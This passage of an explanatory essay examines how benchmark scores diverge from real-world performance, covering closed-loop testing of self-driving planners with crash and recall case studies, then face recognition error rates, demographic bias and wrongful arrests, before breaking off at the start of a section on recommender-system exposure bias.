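In open-loop testing, developers give a planner a recorded moment of human driving and measure how far its proposed path lies from the one the human took. They then move on to the next recorded moment, whatever the planner proposed. In closed-loop testing, usually in a simulator, the car follows the planner's path, and the planner's next input depends on where the car ends up.

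Suppose a planner steers 10 centimetres too far left. In an open-loop test, the next recorded image puts the car back in the middle of the lane. On a road, the car stays 10 centimetres to the left and its cameras show a slightly less familiar view, which makes another mistake more likely. After a few mistakes, the car may be on the lane line. Careful human drivers seldom go there, so the training data has few examples of it.

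Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Let a drive have T steps, and let ε be the probability of a mistake at each step when the program sees situations from an expert's driving. If the program recovered at once from every mistake, it would get Tε steps wrong on average. In the worst case, it never recovers. A first mistake at step t then spoils all T − t + 1 steps from there to the end, so

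expected wrong steps ≤ the sum of ε × (T − t + 1) over all steps = εT(T + 1)/2

Ross and Bagnell's general bound is T²ε, because the mistakes may be concentrated near the start of the drive. A program that makes ten decisions a second for 30 seconds, with a mistake rate of 0.1%, gets 0.3 of its 300 decisions wrong on average if it always recovers, but could get about 45 wrong if it never does. For a one-minute drive, the figures are 0.6 and about 180.

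Real cars usually do better than the worst case because a planner that can steer back to the middle of the lane stops the error from growing. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) proposed a way to teach a program to recover like this. The program drives, an expert labels what it should have done in the situations it reached, and the developers add those examples to the training data. If the expert can recover from any single mistake with little added error, the expected total error grows only in proportion to the number of time steps, T.

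More recordings of ordinary driving are a poor substitute for examples of the situations that matter. Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018), in *ChauffeurNet*, trained a Waymo planner on 30 million examples of human driving and found that plain imitation still couldn't handle complex situations. The planner improved when they added artificial examples in which the car had drifted off course, and penalties for collisions and for leaving the road.

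### Open-loop scores against closed-loop driving

Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, scored the same planners both ways on nuPlan, a large collection of recorded city driving with a simulator. Each simulated drive lasts 15 seconds, and the other vehicles either repeat their recorded movements or react to the planner's car. All scores run from 0 to 100.

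| Planner | Open-loop | Closed-loop, others replayed | Closed-loop, others react |
|---|---|---|---|
| The human driver's recorded path | 100 | 94 | 80 |
| Small network that sees only the lane's centre line and the car's own motion | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| Simple rule for following the car ahead | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| Rules that simulate several paths and pick the best | 42 | 93 | 92 |

The small network has the best open-loop score of the three programs but drives worst. The rule-based planners propose paths that differ from the human's but can still be safe. Even a perfect copy of the human's path scores only 80 when the other vehicles react, because it can't respond when they depart from the recording.

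*Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2024) found a similar weakness in nuScenes, a popular set of recorded drives. A simple network that received the car's motion but no camera images predicted the recorded path about as accurately as the leading camera-based models. Nearly three quarters of nuScenes is driving straight ahead, where the car's current speed and direction are enough to predict the next few seconds. A network without camera images can therefore score well on nuScenes, even though it would also drive straight ahead when a child runs into the road.

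Part of this problem is a lack of variety in the test data, which developers can fix within open-loop testing. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2024) built *Bench2Drive*, a closed-loop benchmark of 220 short simulated routes covering 44 kinds of difficult situation. A network that used only the car's own motion completed none of the routes successfully, and its open-loop error on this more varied data was the highest of the models tested. Among better models, though, a lower open-loop error did not always mean better driving. UniAD had an average error of 0.73 metres and a driving score of 46 out of 100, while DriveAdapter had a larger error, 1.01 metres, but a higher driving score, 64.

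Closed-loop scores have since risen quickly. On Bench2Drive, *SimLingo* (Renz and colleagues, 2025) reached 85, and *LEAD* (Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reached 95 by the end of that year. Nguyen and colleagues noticed that the expert program the network copied could see things the network's sensors could not, such as cars hidden behind other cars. They limited the expert's view so that the network could see the reason for everything it copied. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, 2025) trained a planner entirely by having copies of it drive among one another for 1.6 billion simulated kilometres. The planner averaged 17.5 years of continuous simulated driving between incidents.

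These results show that developers can largely solve compounding error in simulated situations, but are weaker evidence about real roads. Developers know Bench2Drive's 44 kinds of situation in advance and can train on them. The self-play planner received the positions of nearby vehicles directly, so its 17.5 years did not test whether it could recognise things in camera images.

### Tempe, 2018

Uber's test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

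The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The car was about 110 metres away, travelling at about 44 miles per hour, and had ample room to stop. The software first classified her as a vehicle, then switched several times between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle". Each time the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions. Without them it couldn't tell she was moving steadily across the road, so it treated her as stationary or as travelling along a lane.

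Uber's software detected the impending collision only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before any hard braking to guard against false alarms, and had switched off the car's built-in Volvo emergency braking. The safety driver had been looking at a phone that was streaming a television show.

The software would have scored well at locating objects for most of those 5.6 seconds, and its classification score would have included some wrong labels. Neither score would have shown that changing an object's label erased the history that the next part of the software needed. Engineers have to test detection, tracking and planning together on a whole encounter to find that fault.

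Developers also have to think of an encounter before they can include it in a test set. According to the NTSB, Uber's design made no allowance for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although people do this every day. Uber later ran the recorded encounter through revised software, which identified Herzberg 88 metres away and began to brake more than four seconds before the original impact. This crash therefore fits the view that developers mostly need to add missing cases.

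### San Francisco, 2023

The Cruise crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 was stranger. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of the driverless car, which braked but also hit her and stopped with her underneath. It then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the engineering consultancy Exponent did the technical analysis. Their 2024 report says the car detected the collision but misclassified it as a blow to its side. Pulling over is sensible after a minor side impact, because a car that stops in a traffic lane can cause another crash. One of the cameras showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, but the software only briefly detected them and never tracked them. Exponent thought an attentive human driver would have known that something had happened and would have investigated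 before moving on.

No recorded human drive contains this sequence up to the last decision, because it depends on where the Cruise car stopped and what its software inferred. An engineer doing a hazard analysis could still have asked what would happen if the car pulled over after a collision with someone trapped beneath it. Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that they would remain stopped after such a crash.

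In the recall filing, Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could have recurred once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its fleet had driven about 5 million miles without a driver. At those rates, the probability of at least one such crash in that distance is between about 5% and 39%.

### School buses that Waymo's cars passed

In most of the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. Waymo's cars normally did, and NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains the company's account of what went wrong when they didn't.

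Waymo had designed its software to keep its cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. After that, some cars stopped for a school bus, then drove on while children might have been crossing, because the software determined that the cars were in the bus's way. The first known case was on 22 September. Waymo finished updating all 3,067 affected vehicles on 17 November and filed the recall on 10 December. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

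A school bus is an easily foreseeable hazard. The harm came from the way an old rule used forecasts from a new method, introduced in a software update. The new method could have forecast more accurately on recorded drives and still caused this behaviour. Engineers could have found the problem by rerunning closed-loop simulations of encounters with stopped school buses after each update, provided the simulated car waited long enough for the rule to take effect.

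Violations continued after the recall. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one in Austin on 12 January 2026, after the update. A Waymo car stopped for the bus and sent a query to a remote worker in Michigan about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus during the same stop.

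This violation had a different immediate cause, so the software fix may have worked as intended. But the children and the regulator have little reason to care which part of the system failed. A test of the driving software alone would miss the remote worker's mistake, much as a pedestrian detector's score doesn't measure what the driver is doing.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into whether the remedy had been adequate. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the incidents NHTSA identified came after the update, according to *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026). Most incidents could fall after the fix even if the rate per mile had dropped, because the faulty software was in wide use for about two months and the period after the fix was much longer. *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software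 Fix* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) points out that NHTSA marked the total count confidential, so outsiders can't calculate the rate. Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

### Roadworks on the freeway

Waymo began carrying the public on freeways in November 2025. Its cars started having trouble with freeway roadworks the following spring, and NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes the sequence of events.

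In April 2026, Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix, once on the 11th and five times on the 19th. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learned of closures and responded to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. In some cases, the software had failed to recognise the zone or had given more weight to avoiding other freeway hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and recalled 3,871 vehicles in June. The new software recognised construction zones better, gave them higher priority and slowed the car when it might be in one. Freeway trips resumed on 25 June, and every driverless vehicle had the update by the 29th.

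Eight more closed-lane incidents followed between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). One car also tried to overtake police who were deliberately slowing traffic, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" and barred Waymo from the state's freeways. Waymo then stopped all freeway trips, which it had offered in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

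On 19 November, Waymo filed two more recalls. Rivers gives the number of vehicles as 4,488, apparently the whole fleet, while at least one news report gives 3,871, the number from the June filing. One recall concerns the closed lanes, and Waymo was still working on a remedy. The other concerns police officers who direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) traces this second recall to a collision in which a car was following an officer's directions when something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had completed the update for this recall on 6 November.

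The closed-lane incidents and the school bus cases in the 2025 recall caused no collisions or injuries, so they are compatible with Waymo's low crash rate. That rate also has little bearing on freeways, which Waymo leaves out of its comparison with human drivers. But people working on foot in a closed lane rely on the closure to keep cars away from them, and a car that enters the lane puts them in danger that an injury count doesn't include unless someone is hit.

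With a growing test suite, a repaired failure should stay repaired. Waymo's cars had six incidents that led to one set of changes, seven more that led to a recall, and eleven after the recall. Nobody outside Waymo can say whether the rate rose or fell, because the company doesn't publish its freeway miles by month. Even so, the June tests cannot have covered the range of closed lanes that the cars met in October.

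### When the system includes a driver

Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (Supervised) steer, brake and accelerate, but the driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary. The car's safety therefore depends on both the software and the driver, and no test set of recorded images measures how attentive the driver is.

NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes in an investigation of Autopilot that it closed in April 2024. It concluded that foreseeable misuse by the driver had played an apparent role in at least 13 fatal crashes. For 109 crashes, investigators had enough data to judge when an attentive driver could have seen the hazard. The hazard was visible for at least five seconds before impact in 59 of these crashes, and for at least ten seconds in 19. So in many cases the software failed to handle a hazard that an alert driver would probably have avoided.

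NHTSA thought Tesla's checks on the driver's attention were too weak for a system that people could use so freely. Under ISO 21448, the manufacturer has to address this kind of foreseeable misuse. Tesla recalled about 2 million cars in December 2023 to add warnings and controls. When NHTSA closed its investigation, it opened a query into whether that remedy worked, partly because crashes had continued and drivers could easily reverse some of the changes.

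Warnings may also teach drivers how to satisfy the monitor. In 2024, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reported on 14 volunteers who drove 12,161 miles with Autopilot over about a month and triggered 3,858 attention warnings. Over the weeks, they got better at responding before a warning escalated. The institute also saw them learn how long they could look away or do something else between reminders, so the improvement may not mean that they were paying more attention. The study was small and measured behaviour rather than crashes.

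A supervised car's crash record can't be used to approve the same software for driverless use, because it leaves out the mistakes that the driver corrected. It also isn't a safe guide to how often supervised cars will crash with better software, since drivers may respond to the improvement by watching the road less.

### Missing cases or an endless supply?

Philip Koopman, the safety researcher behind UL 4600, doubts that developers can make self-driving cars safe by fixing failures one at a time. In *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018), he argues that this approach works if most dangerous surprises belong to a manageable number of kinds that each turn up fairly often. It works badly if the surprises have a heavy tail, meaning that very many kinds, each extremely rare, together make up a large share of the danger.

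Suppose that surprises of kind i occur λ_i times per mile, and that engineers permanently fix each kind as soon as it has happened once. After M miles, the expected rate of surprises from kinds nobody has yet seen is

the sum of λ_i × e^(−λ_i M) over all kinds

Two hypothetical fleets each start with one dangerous surprise per million miles. The first faces 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once in 100 million miles. After 300 million miles, its engineers have found and fixed about 95 of them, and the rate has dropped to one surprise per 20 million miles. The second fleet faces 100,000 kinds, each occurring once in 100 billion miles. Over the same distance, its engineers have fixed about 300 different problems, but the rate has fallen by only 0.3%.

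A company can estimate which of these positions it is in. Under the same assumptions, it can divide the number of kinds it has seen exactly once by the miles driven to estimate the rate at which new kinds will appear. The statistician I. J. Good published this method in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing. The first fleet would have seen about 15 kinds exactly once, and the second about 300. For this estimate, the company has to log every surprise in its own driving, including those that hurt nobody, and count them before any fix hides a repeat.

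Most of the failures described here involved ordinary hazards, such as pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks, school buses stopping, and crews closing freeway lanes at night. Floods, the subject of another Waymo recall, are also ordinary. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) says that on faster roads a car might slow for a flooded lane it couldn't cross, but not stop. Anyone listing the hazards for an American robotaxi would include all of these. Only the Cruise crash, and perhaps the officer hidden from view, looks like the rare combinations Koopman has in mind. To this extent, the evidence favours missing test cases, rather than an endless supply of surprises, as the explanation for the failures.

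But construction zones vary. The closure may start at a ramp or in the middle of the road, behind signs, cones or a police car, and the safe response depends on what the other traffic is doing. Waymo's engineers knew about the category from April onwards and still met variants that their changes didn't handle. Whether the number of situations looks finite therefore depends partly on how finely engineers divide them. Good's estimate has the same weakness, because somebody has to decide when two closed lanes count as the same kind of situation.

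The calculation also assumes that each fix is permanent and breaks nothing else. Waymo's August 2025 release introduced a dangerous response to school buses that earlier versions didn't have. When updates are frequent, some new failures come from the updates themselves, and these would keep appearing even if the roads never changed. Rerunning old tests in a closed loop is the right defence against these failures, and it is much more feasible than predicting every situation a city might produce.

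For other situations, Waymo has repeatedly narrowed its operating conditions. It stopped using freeways while it worked on how its cars handle closed lanes, and NHTSA describes the interim remedy for floods as tighter weather limits and updated maps. This approach works without a complete list of cases, as long as the company can predict where or when trouble will occur. Waymo can't keep its cars away from every street where a school bus might stop or a police officer might step into an intersection, so the driving system has to handle those situations.

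## Face recognition: does a laboratory error rate hold in a police search?

A laboratory error rate for face recognition covers only the software, tested on the pictures and gallery that the testers chose. In a police search, the software only suggests who a person might be. A self-driving car can injure somebody without anyone else making a mistake, but a wrong match sends an innocent person to jail only if a reviewer accepts it, a detective acts on it and, usually, a judge signs a warrant.

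### From a photograph to a score

Engineers call the list of numbers that the network produces for a face an embedding or template. One common similarity score for two embeddings a and b is the cosine of the angle between them:

s(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The owner of the system, not the developer, usually picks the threshold that a pair has to reach to count as a match.

To interpret a similarity score, you need to know how often photographs of two different people score as high. In *Face Recognition*, Grother (2026) of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the best-known public tests of this software, gives the example of two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. One recent program gave the pair 6,803.72 and another gave it 0.4118. Both are strong matches, because fewer than one in 2 million pairs of different people score that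 high on either program. A program from 2014 gave the pair 2,521, which is weak evidence of a match because nearly half of all pairs of different people scored at least as high.

### Checking one face and searching millions

Unlocking a phone by face is a one-to-one comparison between the face at the camera and the owner's face on file. Apple says a random stranger has about a one in a million chance of unlocking someone else's phone with Face ID. That is a good false match rate for a phone because few strangers ever try to unlock it.

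In a gallery search, the software compares one picture with every stored face. If the false match rate is f, the gallery holds N other people and the comparisons are independent, then

expected false matches = N × f

probability of at least one = 1 − (1 − f)^N

If the false match rate f is one in a million, software searching 10 million faces would return about ten false matches per search. The chance of it returning none is about one in 22,000. To return a false match in only 3 of every 1,000 searches of 12 million faces, it would need a false match rate of about one in 4 billion.

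Testers therefore measure gallery searches directly. They search for people who are in the gallery and count how often the software finds them, which is the hit rate. They also search for people who are not in the gallery and count how often the software returns anyone who scores above the threshold, which NIST calls the false positive identification rate, or false alarm rate.

### Results on good and poor pictures

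The best software hardly ever fails on police mugshots. NIST's public ranking compares miss rates at a fixed false alarm rate of 3 in 1,000 (Biometric Update, *NEC facial recognition takes top score*). The Japanese company NEC had an error rate of 0.07% on a gallery of 12 million mugshots in early 2025 (Biometric Update, *NEC and Keyless identify high marks in NIST face biometrics benchmark*). By August 2026, IDEMIA Public Security had taken first place on that gallery (IDEMIA Public Security, 2026).

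NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) warned that its low error rates came from "mostly excellent" mugshots, taken with an attendant present. Those photos show people facing a camera in good light, whereas police often have a frame from a shop's ceiling camera.

NIST has also tested software on video of people who were walking or not looking at the camera. *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)* (Hom, Grother and Ngan, 2025) compares the best programs of 2015 and 2024 on the same footage.

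| Footage | People in gallery | False positives allowed | Best miss rate, 2015 | Best miss rate, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airport boarding gate | 48,000 | 1 | 9% | 0% |
| Public space | 4,800 | 10 | 26% | 1% |
| Sports arena | 480 | 200 | 24% | 3% |
| Airport concourse | 48,000 | 10 | 35% | 5% |
| News footage | 935 | 100 | 62% | 20% |

Despite major progress, the best program still missed one person in five in the news footage, where people often turn their heads far to one side. The gallery held fewer than a thousand people, and the test allowed 100 false positives. In a separate test with long lenses, software could recognise people at 300 metres, but accuracy fell sharply at 650 metres and beyond.

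Old photographs are another weakness. Grother reports that Clearview AI's software, searching a gallery of 1.6 million people, missed 15.5% of women and 22.3% of men whose stored picture was taken ten years earlier, when they were young teenagers. Some other programs did much better.

Grother shows that a bad picture can make the software match the wrong person more often, as well as miss the right one. When a face is only 32 by 24 pixels, the software can give a high score to images of two different people, and turning the head to one side can raise both kinds of error. A threshold that gives one false match in a million on mugshots may therefore give many more on frames from a distant camera.

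### When the culprit is not in the gallery

Police investigators often search without a similarity threshold. The software returns a fixed number of candidates, perhaps eight or fifty, in order of similarity, and an officer looks through them. This helps with poor pictures, because the right person may appear on the list despite a low score. But the software returns a full list even if the culprit has never had a mugshot taken, and then every name on it is wrong. Grother therefore puts the software's false alarm rate in such searches at 100%.

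The British government commissioned a test of the software that UK police forces use to search the Police National Database, which holds more than 19 million custody photographs. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports the results. The laboratory photographed 401 actors, extras and police cadets and searched for them in a gallery of about 180,000 images. With no threshold on the similarity score, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches, or 99.9%.

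The table shows what the laboratory's rates would mean for 1,000 police searches if the culprit were in the gallery in 600 of them. The 600 is an invented figure.

| Threshold | Searches that find the culprit | Searches for an absent culprit that name somebody else |
|---|---|---|
| None | 599 | 400 |
| 0.70 | 599 | 130 |
| 0.80 | 594 | 11 |
| 0.85 | 584 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 551 | 0 |

With no match threshold, the same software is 99.9% accurate in the laboratory's headline test but ranks an innocent person first in 40% of police searches. The results differ because the test leaves out people who aren't in the gallery, not because the software has malfunctioned.

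A threshold of 0.85 would work less well in a police search than the table suggests. The test pictures were mostly sharp and well posed, so true matches from security cameras would probably score lower, and police would miss more of them. The national database is also about 105 times the size of the test gallery. If false matches fell evenly across searches, the 2.7% false alarm rate at a threshold of 0.80 would rise to about 94%. False matches actually cluster on certain faces, so the rise would be smaller, but the rate is still unlikely to stay at 2.7%.

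Grother describes a compromise that Clearview AI uses, in which the officer searches with a high threshold and, if nothing comes back, can lower it and search again. In the invented example, 449 searches return nothing at 0.90, and the culprit is absent from the gallery in 400 of them. Repeating those 449 searches at 0.70 finds 47 more culprits but also returns 130 innocent people. A candidate from the repeat search is therefore much weaker evidence than one from the original search, and a detective who receives only a name and a picture can't tell which search produced them.

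### Live cameras and rare suspects

Police also use cameras that compare every passer-by with a watchlist. Here the difficulty is that almost nobody who walks past is wanted. Let π be the share of passers-by who are on the watchlist, h the hit rate and a the rate of false alerts among everyone else. Then

share of alerts that are correct = πh / (πh + (1 − π)a)

Suppose that 100,000 people pass the camera and 10 of them are on the watchlist. The software recognises 90% of those 10 and gives one false alert for every 6,000 other people. It therefore gives 9 true alerts and about 17 false ones, so about 35% of its alerts are correct. If 100 of the people were on the watchlist, the same software would give 90 true alerts and about 17 false ones, so about 84% would be correct. This percentage depends on how many people on the watchlist pass the camera, so a laboratory can't measure it without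 knowing where the police will put the camera.

A stricter threshold produces far fewer false alerts. London's Metropolitan Police reported 10 false alerts among more than 3 million faces in the year to September 2025, or about one in 300,000. At that rate, scanning 100,000 passers-by would produce a false alert about a third of the time. The force also reported 962 arrests from these deployments. These field figures are useful, but they can't include the wanted people whom the cameras failed to recognise, so they don't show how many arrests the police missed because of the strict threshold.

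The American pharmacy chain Rite Aid had a much worse experience with cameras meant to spot shoplifters. The Federal Trade Commission found that the system produced "thousands of false-positive matches", as quoted by Hom and colleagues. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports that staff confronted customers, searched an 11-year-old girl and banned some people from stores. Stores that mostly served Black and Asian communities had higher false positive rates. Regulators barred the company from using the technology in its stores for five years.

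### Whose faces the software confuses

Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru made differences in error rates between demographic groups widely known with *Gender Shades* (2018). They tested three commercial programs that classified faces as male or female. The error rate reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women and never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. These are error rates for classifying gender, not for identifying individuals, though people often cite them as error rates for face recognition.

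NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) tested identification in 189 programs, using 18.27 million images. In one-to-one comparisons, many programs falsely matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces, depending on the program.

False matches are still much more common for some demographic groups than for others. In Grother's 2026 results, one program using a single threshold falsely matched pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35 about once in 24,000 comparisons, and pairs of Ghanaian men of the same ages about once in 1,550. In gallery searches, with a different threshold nominally set to give two false alarms per 1,000 searches, one program gave a false alarm in about one search in 16 for East Asian women and one in 1,300 for Eastern European men.

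The National Physical Laboratory found the same kind of gap in the UK police software. It could detect the gap only because it scored each group separately.

| Group | False alarm rate, threshold 0.80 | Hit rate, threshold 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 0.0% | 90.5% |
| White women | 0.1% | 92.1% |
| Asian men | 5.3% | 99.0% |
| Asian women | 3.0% | 96.9% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 83.0% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 90.1% |

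These figures are imprecise because each group had 45 to 86 people. The standard error for Black women's false alarm rate is 2.6 percentage points. Still, chance is very unlikely to explain the gap between Black women and Black men. At a threshold of 0.90, the software gave no false alarms for any group, but it found Black men less often than any other group.

A false alarm harms the person in the gallery who resembles the culprit. Most wrong candidates belong to the same group as the person police are looking for, so the laboratory also calculated which groups the wrong candidates would come from if police searches followed the pattern of arrests in England and Wales. White men made up 69% of those arrests but 29% of the wrong top candidates at a threshold of 0.70. Asian men made up 7% of arrests and 27% of wrong candidates, while Black women made up 1% of arrests and 9% of wrong candidates.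 The calculation uses a gallery with equal numbers from each group, which the national database is unlikely to have, so the real shares will differ.

UK police could have used a newer version of this software. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* notes that the database ran version 5.5 when 5.9 was current, and the vendor says its upgrades have greatly reduced bias. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report that forces successfully pressed to use a system they knew to be biased, after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. A stricter setting is partly meant to produce fewer suspects, though the forces were right that it also misses some culprits. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, said in its *Statement on the National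 Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that nobody had told it about the bias, despite regular meetings.

The government has bought a replacement from Idemia. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) reports that it can search accurately at settings with no significant demographic variation. That is encouraging, but a test with only a few hundred people can find no significant variation even when some exists. In the test of the old software at a threshold of 0.85, the false alarm rate was 1.2% for Black women and zero for white women, yet the laboratory considered the differences at that threshold too small to count as statistically significant.

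### Three arrests

In 2024, police arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio on suspicion of trying to cash a fraudulent check in Kentucky. Prosecutors dropped the charges after Osorio showed that he hadn't been at the bank. He sued Ryan Kilmer, a detective in Florence, alleging that Kilmer had relied on a face match alone. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that a federal judge, Chad Meredith, let the case proceed in November 2026. Meredith wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI".

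According to Osorio's complaint, Florence police policy already barred this, allowing officers to use a match as a lead but not to establish someone's identity. The warrant should have been a further check, but Meredith saw "good reason" to believe that Kilmer wouldn't have got one if he had fully explained how he identified Osorio. Kilmer denies wrongdoing, and the ruling doesn't decide whether he is liable.

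A Tennessee woman spent six months in jail over thefts in North Dakota after a false face recognition match. Her lawsuit alleges that North Dakota police treated the match as sufficient grounds for an arrest and had no other evidence (McConvey, 2026, *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*). If that is right, the police failed to collect any evidence that they could have weighed against the match.

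When police arrested Richard Dillon in 2023 for allegedly trying to lure a child from a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, he told them that he had been more than 300 miles away. According to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*, the facial recognition match was the main evidence that police used against his alibi. An alibi is a useful check on a match because it doesn't depend on what the suspect looks like, but the police gave more weight to the match. The authorities later cleared Dillon, and he joined a lawsuit in June 2026.

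None of these accounts reports the similarity score, the threshold or whether the real culprit was in the gallery, so outsiders can't tell whether the software made an error that was rare in laboratory tests or did what it always does when the culprit is absent. If tests measure the wrong thing, harm should occur even when software is as accurate in use as in the laboratory. The arrests are compatible with that view, but without these details they don't establish it. They fit the safety engineers' account better, because in each case an ordinary check outside the software could have prevented the harm.

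### How well people check a match

Police forces usually answer worries about false matches by pointing to human review. The UK Home Office says that a trained operator compares the pictures and that an investigating officer then reviews the match along with other evidence. The National Physical Laboratory left human review out of its test.

Comparing photographs of strangers is hard. Grother cites *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, a 2015 paper by David White and colleagues that tested people on candidate lists from a system for screening passport applications. Participants made errors on more than half of the lists for adult faces. Passport officers did no better than students, despite their training and daily use of the system, although specialist facial examiners did about 20 percentage points better.

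For lists of eight candidates, Grother gives a correct rejection rate of 72%. That would mean reviewers picked somebody from 28% of the lists that contained only innocent people. If police reviewers did the same in the 400 searches with no threshold and no culprit in the gallery, they would put forward an innocent person in 112 of them. A second reviewer with the same error rate would reduce this to about 31, but only if the two made their mistakes independently.

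Human reviewers and eyewitnesses probably don't provide an independent check on a face recognition match. The software searches thousands or millions of faces for the one most like the culprit's, so an innocent person at the top of the list is likely to look like the culprit to a reviewer too, and to an eyewitness choosing from a set of photographs. A detective may count the software, the reviewer and the witness as three pieces of evidence, when all of them mostly reflect the same resemblance.

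Grother also shows results from a 2018 study in which forensic examiners, trained reviewers and "super-recognisers" (people with an unusual natural talent for recognising faces) performed about equally well. Some people in each group were far better than others, so a police force could improve its reviews by testing its staff. But Grother rates software as far better than people at comparing unfamiliar faces, especially when the people are tired, untrained or short of time. People may still be better at ruling somebody out from a small feature, such as a mark that appears in only one picture.

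A reviewer who only looks at the two faces again is therefore a weak check on the software. Officers can add more by using information the software didn't have, such as phone records, a timesheet or the suspect's height. Detroit police held Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for 11 hours over a carjacking. The Federation of American Scientists notes that surveillance footage showed the suspect was not pregnant.

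Officers don't reliably do this extra work. Guariglia (2025), in *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*, cites a *Washington Post* investigation that found officers arresting the top match without investigating first. Guariglia writes for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a campaign group that wants to ban police use of face recognition even if it is accurate. McConvey (2026), writing for an industry trade publication, reaches a similar conclusion about Jacksonville in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*.

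### What police gain and what nobody records

Without face recognition software, an officer with a picture of an unknown suspect can show it to colleagues or publish it, but neither method searches 19 million photographs. The Home Office says face searches identify suspects more quickly and can help identify missing or dead people. Sarah Jones, the policing minister, called the technology the biggest breakthrough since DNA matching, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. Police made mistaken arrests long before they had face recognition, often because an eyewitness picked the wrong person. A fair comparison would measure whether police accuse fewer innocent people per crime solved when they use the software.

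Nobody has the figures to compare laboratory error rates with those in police searches. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* lists 31,078 searches of the national database by the Metropolitan Police in 2023–24 and 3,813 by Police Scotland. Those counts show how much police use the tool, but not how often a search identifies the right person. Arrest totals don't show that either, because an arrest doesn't prove that police have found the culprit.

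In the United States, the Federation of American Scientists counted at least nine documented wrongful arrests by March 2026, and CBS News put the number at over a dozen in June. These are minimum figures, because a case usually becomes known only when the person arrested can prove the mistake and gets a lawyer or journalist interested. Some people may have pleaded guilty to a minor charge to get out of jail, and others may never have learned that a face search was involved. Even a complete list of wrongful arrests would not give an error rate without the number of searches.

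To calculate an error rate for its searches, a police force would have to record every search, including those that returned nothing useful. For each, it would need the picture, the threshold, the candidates and their scores, the reviewer's decision and what independent evidence later showed. It would still struggle to learn how often the culprit was in the gallery, since many crimes go unsolved. It could estimate this from a random sample of searches in which other evidence, such as DNA, eventually identified the culprit, though crimes that leave DNA may differ from the rest.

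## Recommender systems: can past clicks show which model is better?

A company that runs a feed or an online shop logs nearly every click, so its developers can compare new models by how well they predict held-out clicks. More than 70% of published studies of recommender systems rely on recorded data in this way, according to a review cited in *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (Mancino, Di Fazio and colleagues, 2026).

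### What the old system never showed

Users can click only on the items they are shown, and the old system chose those items. The click log therefore isn't a random sample of what users like, a problem researchers call exposure bias. An item may have no clicks because users dislike it or because few of them saw it.

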